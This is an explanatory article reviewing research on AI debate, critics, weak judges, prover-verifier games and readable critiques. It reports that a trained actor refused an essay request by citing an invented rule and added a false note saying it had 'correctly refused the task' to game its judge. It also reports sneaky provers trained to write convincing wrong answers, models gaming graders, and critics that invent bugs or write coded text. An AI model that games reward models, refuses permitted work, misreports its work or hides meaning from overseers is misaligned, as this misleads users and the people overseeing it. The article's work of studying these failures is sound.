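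A post about the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also reports how often the judge did some of its own checking, based on reviews of the transcripts in which it reached the correct verdict. The judge's score in the table is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying right and wrong solutions.

| Actor and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
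|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Critics helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the judge checked less when it had a critique to read, and summarised the critic's statement instead of verifying it.

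One programming problem was to find a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The actor's program rejected totals below the number of nodes, n, but the lowest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic stated the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, found that a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3 because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

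In a different pairing, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and confidently rejected the critique. The critique was specific and easy to verify, but the judge had not checked the code, even though its answer looked like verification.

Checking may not be the only reason the pairings differed. In the three successful ones, the critic was also clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. In the other two, they were about equally good, so even a careful judge would have had little to gain. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these explanations from each other or from the models' general ability. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing fell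 from 14.0 to 7.3 points, partly because the original prompt had made the judge too sceptical when it had no critic.

A single good objection was enough if the judge checked it, and further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or just the solution and the critic's opening statement.

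Mathematics problems scored only on the final answer may be a poor test of critiques. In pilot experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, which means a critic can identify a real error in the reasoning even when the answer is right. The DeepMind judge also had to judge the final answer, so after a valid objection to one step it might still have had to solve the problem itself.

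### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

A judge that writes out its reasoning before deciding might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests that have no answer key, such as essays. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to give the same scores, from 0 to 9, either directly or after reasoning. They then trained actor models to earn high scores from the small judges and used gpt-oss-120b to measure whether the responses had improved.

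When the judges did not reason, actors eventually earned nearly perfect scores from the small judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed the decline. When the judges reasoned, both scores rose, and the gpt-oss-120b score rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

Despite this apparent success, the researchers found a strategy for misleading the judge throughout the 100 responses they inspected. For example, when one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the trained actor refused and cited an invented rule against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note saying that it had "correctly refused the task". Warning the judge about this strategy in its instructions did not help.

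The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where a model compares responses, GPT-4.1 chose the trained 8B actor's output over the baseline's about 90% of the time. That put the actor ahead of DeepSeek's R1 and Gemini 2.5.

The note at the end of each response is in effect the actor's critique of its own work. It is false but readable, and few people who had asked for an essay would accept it. Unlike a coded critique, which helps a model but makes no sense to people, this note misleads models in a way that a person would easily notice. People who read a sample of the texts can therefore catch problems that another model misses.

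The judges' accuracy on ordinary responses did little to predict these results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the best small judge that did not reason scored 0.88 and the best one that did scored 0.89, yet the actors trained with them behaved very differently. Each actor found text that its judge overrated, and ordinary test examples contain little text of that kind.

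### When people are the judges

People's prior beliefs also affect how they judge an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few non-experts know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

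Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. For comparison, other participants questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser. The improvement with debate was statistically significant. But the two groups started ten points apart, and the percentages imply that they had only about 92 and 80 members, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could be chance. The 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

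People were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of answers were right after the debate. Of the roughly 28% of answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. Discussing the debate with other participants did not raise accuracy further, but votes among people who had judged independently were more accurate than individual judgements.

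The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models started out more accurate than the people and had less room to improve, but this cannot explain why Gemma ended up doing worse than random guessing. A debate that helps people can make a model less accurate, so tests on model judges are a poor substitute for tests on people.

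An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly how much a single adviser can sway people. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which argued for the truth about half the time, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

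That small change hides two large ones. The study's detailed figures imply the following:

| Adviser's position | Right before the exchange | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| True | 62% | 84% |
| False | 61% | 37% |

Advisers were more persuasive when their position was correct. An adviser with the correct position won over 74.7% of the people who had started out wrong, while one with a false position won over 50.7% of those who had started out right. But more people started out right than wrong, so advisers with false positions had more people to mislead, and the two effects cancelled out.

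Debate protects people by ensuring they hear both sides. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. People's confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. A critique on its own is more like a single adviser than a debate, unless the work's author can reply.

### Evidence or explanation?

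In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority.

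The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore left these sentences to people and tried ten ways of assisting them.

Showing people only the search results and quotations worked best. It helped when the assistant was right and did not hurt when the assistant was wrong. Adding the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on the assistant too much. When people judged the difficult sentences with only the evidence and the assistant decided the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance. The difference is roughly 38 more correct verdicts, all among the 280 sentences that people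 judged.

Si and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier study of fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. People relied too heavily on a model's explanations when these were wrong, but search results did not have this effect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant and so contribute nothing.

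As the people in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice, even the evidence from search results stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. Whether a text is useful therefore depends on what its reader can already do.

### The earlier critique experiments

The debate and fact-checking studies test arguments and evidence rather than ordinary critiques. The best-known human tests of critiques are older and come from OpenAI. In the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, including some that other people had planted deliberately. This is good evidence that critiques direct people's attention to real problems, but it does not show how often a critique persuades someone to reject a good summary.

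*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. When code contained errors that a model had made naturally, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. This preference measures how good the critiques seemed, so on its own it is weak evidence of accuracy. But CriticGPT also caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review the code.

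CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting working code. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Jain and colleagues describe this as a failure to exceed the AI's own performance. That is true of the number of bugs caught, but the people still helped by filtering out false claims. They could do this because a claim about a bug refers to particular lines of code, which a programmer can read or run.

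### Does a reader have to be able to check?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They are interested in complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

In the main example, a model says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person can trust the model, ignore it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds and needs to solve only the mazes where the path runs into a wall. The person and the model together can then do better than the person alone, even if the model is usually less accurate than the person. However, a bad path does not prove that there is no way through.

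Most explanations in this field show which facts or words influenced the model's prediction, such as the phrases that led it to call a hotel review fake. Unlike the path through the maze, these explanations do not show whether the prediction is correct, even if they highlight exactly the phrases the model used. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, though it may still matter to someone looking for faults in the model.

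Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks. In five of them, the explanations let people verify the model's answer, and the person and model together beat either alone in all five. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw just the model's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published.

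One of the five successes has also proved hard to extend. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consulted a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot or people alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two more human studies on a wider range of subjects, in which the groups that received extra help had no overall advantage. People can use a conversation to ask for evidence, but they may also use it to look for support for what they already think.

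The newer results mostly fit the theory. In the fact-checking study, people could check claims against the search results, but the assistant's verdict and confidence gave them a reason not to. Reviewers could reject CriticGPT's invented bugs more easily because they could look at the code. In the programming experiments, where the weak judges were models, critiques also failed to help the two judges that checked less once they had a critique to read.

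Those experiments also show that a checkable claim is not enough to make a judge accurate. The critique about the input 0 was extremely easy to verify, and the judge still got it wrong. The reader also needs the ability, time and inclination to check the critique. Task design affects all three. For example, the instructions can ask the reader to run the failing input before giving a verdict.

People who read debates about mirror life became more accurate, even though they had no practical way to verify what the debaters wrote. This shows that people can benefit from an opposing argument that they cannot fully check. It does not contradict a theory about complementary performance, because people and debaters together still did far worse than a model alone. Their final score was 57.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% on the same questions without reading a debate.

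The false advisers in the COVID-19 study misled readers even though they wrote fluent English, cited sources and answered questions. Their legibility probably made the harm possible. People given gibberish would have had no reason to change their answers, so their accuracy would presumably have stayed at about 61%, but a clear argument for the wrong side lowered it to 37%.

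## Can critiques be trained to stay readable, and what does it cost?

A clear critique can still mislead people, so training has to keep critiques in plain language and also ensure that readers can catch the false ones. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for both, using solutions to grade-school math problems instead of critiques.

The researchers first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This training included a small drift penalty, as did all the paper's runs, but the penalty did not keep the text readable.

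### Training against a deceptive writer

Their remedy was a prover-verifier game, an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using an equal mix of both from the starting model and earlier provers.
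2. The prover practises on a separate set of problems. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins with fresh copies of both models.

The two roles match the two conditions for checkability. The reader must accept the helpful writer's correct solutions (completeness) and reject wrong solutions from any writer (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. Their proof assumes the writer can be any function, which real models only approximate.

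The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for its group. Every solution below the average earns −1. A solution above it gains or loses the difference, depending on whether it suits the role. For example:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
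| Right but unconvincing | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses more for a right solution that fails to convince than for a wrong one that nearly succeeds. This may be one reason the game lowers accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles' styles then stayed so distinct that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of looking for errors. With the reward in the table, the styles were also distinct in early rounds, but by the last round the small model could hardly tell them apart.

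A recognisable style is the same kind of shortcut as the coded critique "velm oq oq 7 tarn". The game discourages such codes because the sneaky prover can copy them. A verifier that relies on the code will then accept wrong solutions, and the next round of training trains it to stop relying on the code.

### What people could check

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were right. This evidence is unusually good because people had to tell right solutions from wrong ones instead of rating how clear they seemed.

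However, the wrong solutions in this test were unintended errors by the helpful prover. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The contractors became less accurate in later rounds as the errors became subtler. One late solution works out the paint needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It sets up the division correctly but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and the rest follows logically, so the answer is four gallons instead of three. Soundness for people therefore remains largely untested, and the training also produces a model that may be better at fooling them.

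The size of the verifier mattered too. The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier cannot check the work, while a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

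Kim and Lee report that the readable prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the one rewarded only for right answers, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this figure overstates the loss from making text readable. In their game, the model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to make that text readable also restricts how the model solves the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without a readability constraint and training a second to turn the first model's working into a readable justification.

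Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026, called a decoupled prover-verifier game. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and fairly weak model, to get right answers, then stopped training it and used it as the solver. Another copy became the translator, which rewrites the solver's work. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince a verifier, Qwen2-1.5B. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

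| System | Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lowers accuracy by only about one problem. But the design nearly guarantees this, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time.

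The 22.3% is also a doubtful baseline. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm from OpenAI's, and they stopped the ordinary game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They add that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

Kim and Lee did not test the translations with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples shows why this is weak evidence that people can check them. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplies to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky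 translator writes nearly the same steps but answers 126. A reader has to work out the missing step to tell which answer is right.

"Faithful" in this paper means only that the translator keeps the solver's final answer. The prompt also asks the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver had reached 168 through two errors that cancelled out, a translator that invented a correct derivation would lose no reward. The proof would be better than the solver's, but it would misrepresent how the solver reached its answer.

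A critic could use the same arrangement, reaching its verdict privately and leaving another model to write the reasons. Readers might then get a clear critique instead of only a verdict, but the other model could make up reasons to fit the verdict.

### Text that a student would expect

Another approach penalises text that would surprise its reader. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe a method from the company Sakana AI. A teacher model sees a problem and its solution and writes an explanation. Other models, the students, later train on such explanations so that they can solve new problems alone. Leaving out two small terms, the teacher's reward is

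reward = S − 3K

S is the average log-probability that a student model gives to the correct solution after reading the explanation. K is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions for each word of the explanation. The teacher predicts with the solution in view and the student without it. For a single position in the text, the difference is

Σ p_teacher(w) × ln(p_teacher(w) / p_student(w)), summed over every possible next word w

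Suppose the teacher opens its explanation of the shirt problem with "33". Because it was given the solution, it may assign that opening a probability of 0.9, while the student assigns it 0.01. The difference at that position is at least 3.8. If the teacher first explains that the discounted price is $30 and the tax is $3, it may then give "33" a probability of 0.99 and the student 0.95, so the difference falls to about 0.02. The reward therefore allows an explanation to state the answer, but penalises stating it before the steps that lead to it.

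With the K term, training on the teacher's explanations raised a 7B student's average on three math and science tests from 39.2% to 49.5%. Without it, the teacher learned to copy out the solution as its explanation, even though an ordinary drift penalty was still in place, and the student's average fell to 34.1%.

Here the requirement that made the text more natural also made it more useful. Cetin and colleagues score the student on new problems, where copying a solution doesn't help. Training a critic with a judge that only has to rule on the current problem doesn't discourage leaks in this way.

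The method tests whether text is predictable to a model, not whether it is true or clear to a person. A mistake that the student tends to make will be predictable to it, and the method penalizes insights that are correct but unexpected. Cetin and colleagues tested no human readers. Pal and colleagues asked people about a related method, which builds combinations from the least surprising sentences. People ranked one combination as easier to understand than all the alternatives. But when a different model chose the sentences, the result was no clearer than the reasoning of a single model, GPT-OSS-20B.

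### Other readers

Developers can also reward a writer when its text helps a model that did not train with it. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) turns the partial-trace test into such a reward. The researchers cut off the writer's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller, fixed model finish it. Most of the writer's reward depends on whether the smaller model gets the right answer.

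A fixed reader can't learn a new code along with the writer, but the writer can still exploit the reader's existing habits. Partial reasoning that already states the answer can also still earn the reward. Roytburg and colleagues found that their rankings of models by transfer utility changed little when they left out such text, with an average correlation of 0.84. But those models had not been trained on that score, so it had not rewarded them for stating the answer early.

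Adding more model readers may not help much if they behave similarly. Roytburg and colleagues got nearly the same rankings from two small readers, with a correlation of 0.90. This agreement makes the measure reliable, but it also suggests that a second small model will often approve whatever the first one approved.

Paraphrasing each critique before the judge reads it removes any signal in the exact wording, but leaves false claims in place. For example, explanations from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders kept most of their score after paraphrasing.

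### People as raters

The most direct way to keep critiques readable is to reward the ones people rate highly. This is expensive, and people can prefer a false critique to a true one because it is better written. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, people readily accepted convincing explanations of wrong answers.

Asking people to check specific claims should help more than asking for a general rating, but people also make mistakes when they check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes those mistakes in a mathematical model. In its setup, a person questions a language model's claim one detail at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks succeed.

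Suppose each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, even counting the person's mistakes, and lets a true claim through 95% of the time. After five checks, at most about 3% of false claims get through, but only about 77% of true claims do. After ten, at most about 0.1% of false claims and about 60% of true claims get through. Stricter checking therefore rejects more true claims, even if the model that wrote the text is as accurate as before.

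Smaller checks can help by making slips rarer, provided that they still have a known chance of exposing a false claim. This is easy to arrange for a conference timetable, where a person can check randomly chosen entries for clashes, but much harder for an essay. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

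The paper's experiments used models in place of people. The checking model rejected most of the wrong answers that another model was told to defend. In ordinary use, though, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Which remedy stops which failure?

Of the four critiques of the $34 answer to the shirt problem, only (a) is both true and informative. It explains that the tax applies to the discounted price. The table shows how each remedy should affect the other three. These predictions are based on how the remedies work, because the training experiments above used solutions and explanations instead of critiques.

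| Remedy | (b) "A quarter of $40 is $8" | (c) "33" | (d) "velm oq oq 7 tarn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it if the penalty is strong enough |
| Deceptive critic in training | Stops it if the judge can check the sum | Makes it useless to a judge that can't do the sum | Stops it |
| Penalty for surprising a student | Stops it unless the student makes the same mistake | Stops it unless the answer is obvious | Stops it |
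| Judge that did not train with the critic | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it |
| Paraphrasing | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it |
| Human ratings | Stop it if raters check the sum | Stop it if raters want a reason | Stop it |

A deceptive critic undermines (c) by writing "36" when the solution is right. A judge that can't do the sum can't tell the two numbers apart, so it learns to ignore both.

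Gibberish is the easiest failure to prevent, and a code made of sensible remarks, such as the one about layout and notation, is harder to prevent. Such a code would survive both a drift penalty and paraphrasing. Human raters might not notice it, but a deceptive critic could use it to mislead the judge.

Three of the six remedies don't catch the false reason in (b) because they don't compare the critique with the work. Meta-verification and rewards based on human reasons do. The related questions in GEN-U address leaked answers by testing whether the reader has learned anything beyond the answer.

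None of these remedies ensures faithfulness, because a critic that recalled the answer from its training data and then wrote (a) would satisfy them all.

### When does readability cost accuracy?

Experiments have found a large tax, a small one or none at all, depending on the method and the models.

| Study and method | Accuracy without the readability requirement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, prover-verifier game | About 80% | About 60% |
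| Kim and Lee, ordinary game | 57.0% | 22.3% |
| Kim and Lee, decoupled game | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen writer and Qwen reader | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen writer and Llama reader | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama writer and Llama reader | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Cetin and colleagues, students' accuracy | 34.1% | 49.5% |

Only Kirchner and colleagues confirmed that the text was easier for people to judge, so the other rows show the change in accuracy from a requirement that may not have made the text more readable. The rows for Lee and colleagues come from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Their paper gives the first model's score without the requirement as 76.2% in one place and 76.8% in another, so the gain to 77.0% is negligible. On easier problems the gain was clearer, from 89.4% to 92.0%.

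Readability doesn't require the 20-point loss of accuracy in OpenAI's experiment, because every grade-school problem has a short, readable solution. The loss probably came from the training, which gave correct solutions a lower reward if they failed to convince and used one model to write both right and wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to write wrong solutions interfered with learning to write right ones. The measured gap would also have been smaller if they had stopped training the comparison model earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read.

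The choice of reader also affects accuracy. With the same Qwen writer, replacing a Qwen reader with a Llama reader of similar size lowered accuracy by three points. The Llama reader may have failed to finish some good reasoning. If so, the writer lost rewards for correct work, and the reader's weaknesses influenced what the writer learned.

With the readability requirement, the Llama writer was five points less accurate on single attempts, but its most common answer among 64 attempts was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% without the requirement. Its right answers were more consistent, so the requirement helps if developers can run many attempts.

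Training critiques to be readable may reduce accuracy only slightly when the critic can reason privately before it writes. The critic can find the error in its private reasoning, so making the critique readable need not make the verdict worse. In the studies of generative reward models, extra rewards for well-founded critiques left verdicts as accurate as before or improved them. But separating the critique from the private reasoning also makes it easier for the critique to differ from the reasoning behind the verdict.

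Keeping critiques readable is likely to sacrifice more accuracy when the work is too hard for its reader. A critic can explain an error in a shirt's price in one sentence, but showing a non-specialist why a long proof fails may require pages of background. If the critique must be short, the critic may do better by reporting a simpler error that the reader can check and leaving out the most important one.

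## Should a critique be judged by usefulness or by understanding?

If the most accurate critic available writes critiques that nobody can follow, its owner has to decide whether accuracy is enough. Critiques can be judged by usefulness, meaning how much they improve what their reader (a person or a model) does next, or by understanding, meaning whether a person can follow them and see why they support the verdict. Researchers have defended both tests, often for different uses.

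### The case for usefulness

The argument has four premises:

1. A critique is a tool for getting better verdicts, revisions or models, and has no other purpose.
2. Researchers can measure accuracy, whereas ratings of clarity often mislead them.
3. Some correct critiques will be beyond any human reader.
4. People can stay in control without reading critiques, by auditing the results and setting the rules.

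If all four hold, developers should judge a critique only by its effects.

Kenton and colleagues come closest to this view, but only for training, after which they discard the critic. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that it may lie. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a similar view of reasoning models, saying in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain away how they do it.

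Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also ran the maze experiments with swapped traces, presented a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning against treating a model's intermediate text as thought. Kambhampati compares such text to words that people mumble to jog their memory, which can work almost regardless of what the words are. This is a reason not to judge a trace by how sensible it sounds, but it doesn't justify systems that nobody understands. Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that a fake theory is worse than admitting that you have none.

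The claim that critiques have only one purpose fits a critic that developers discard after training, but it fits less well when the critique reaches someone with a stake in the verdict. If a reviewing model rejects a programmer's code, the programmer needs to know what to fix and may want to dispute the rejection. The comparison with mumbling is also harder to apply to critiques than to traces, because a model writes a trace for its own use, while a critique makes claims about work that other people can inspect. Those claims can be false however much they help a judge, as "A quarter of $40 is $8" would be.

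Clarity ratings are misleading, since people gave the lowest ratings to the traces that most models learned best from. But researchers can measure understanding without ratings by having people sort right solutions from wrong ones, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Accuracy also has to be measured separately for each reader. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike reports that OpenAI's code critics got better at finding planted bugs, but that a test of whether they helped people tell working programs from broken ones was inconclusive.

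Some correct critiques will plausibly be beyond human readers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than one that only predicts the fold. A critic of protein designs might therefore be right for reasons that it would be too expensive to train a model to explain. That is a reason to use its verdicts, but the accompanying text would be worthless to a person, who could do just as well with the verdict and a record of how often such verdicts have been right. Other critiques are hard for people to understand only because they are long, and dividing the reading among several people or using a proof checker may solve that.

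Auditing results instead of reading critiques addresses a practical problem. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far too much for people to judge quickly. They expect current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. But auditors must be able to tell good results from bad ones, and the experiment used mathematics problems with known answers. Their own audit also relied on reading the transcripts, which is how they found the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. If the critic had written in code, they could still have measured the actor's accuracy but would have learned much less about what was going wrong.

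### The case for understanding

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Oversight matters most where nobody knows the right answers, and nobody can measure accuracy there.
2. A model can learn to game a score that comes from a single reader.
3. The critic and the judge may share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence.
4. A person who cannot follow a critique cannot contest it or notice when it stops working.

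Leike describes the problem of missing answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a model, including in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

Leike's example of a missing answer is whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long task. Nobody wants to find out by letting the agent cause harm. Developers can sometimes hire better experts to supply answers, but that stops working once the models know more than any expert. Leike proposes taking a response of unknown quality and planting a flaw in it. The altered version is almost certainly worse, so developers know which of the two a critic should prefer. They can train other models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This allows some measurement of usefulness without an answer key,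 but Leike warns that planted flaws are difficult to make natural. Judging critiques by whether people understand them doesn't supply the missing answers either, because a person may fully understand a false critique and believe it, as many people did with the false advisers in the COVID-19 study.

There is good evidence that a model trained to satisfy a single reader can learn to game that reader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write stories or plan experiments, using a grader about as capable as the model in training. A stronger model stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the grader's scores kept rising. The remedy was to stop, collect new written feedback from the expert, and retrain the grader on it. A grader trained on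 the full feedback was much harder to game than one trained only on the expert's scores, so the expert's reasons contained information that the scores did not. But that grader was a model, and the experiment does not show that a person would have found the reasons clear. Models can also learn to game people, so using a human judge does not remove the problem.

Shared errors are easy to underestimate. Suppose a critic and a judge each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, 10% do, and the two agree more often. Using models from different developers should help, though models that learned from similar text may still make similar mistakes. A human reader differs more from these models than another model would. However, a critic that learns to satisfy people may come to share their errors too, and then a person's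 agreement is no better evidence than the judge's.

The last premise is the hardest to answer. Suppose a change in the drawing software causes a critic that reviews bridge plans to start objecting to beams that are not in them. An engineer who can read the critiques may notice the same day, but one who can't may have to wait for a bridge to fail. Statistical monitoring can replace reading where outcomes arrive soon, as they do for weather forecasts, but not where they take decades. Still, the premise requires only a few qualified auditors who can check particular claims, which is possible without understanding everything behind them.

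### Explanations that must predict well and seem plausible

An earlier proposal, Paul Christiano's "learning the prior" (2020), applies both tests at once. It would combine what a machine can learn from data with what people find believable. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using photographs of dogs.

Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow, and the task is to label new photos in which some huskies are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photos equally well:

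- a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf;
- a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky.

An ordinary image classifier may learn the second rule and fail on grass. Most people would find the first far more believable. Imitative generalisation uses this by searching for a set of written instructions, z, that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over the labelled photos

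Here prior(z) is how probable a person thinks the instructions z are before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person assigns to the correct label y for photo x if they accept the instructions. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Models also imitate people's judgements during the search, because the search requires far more judgements than people could make.

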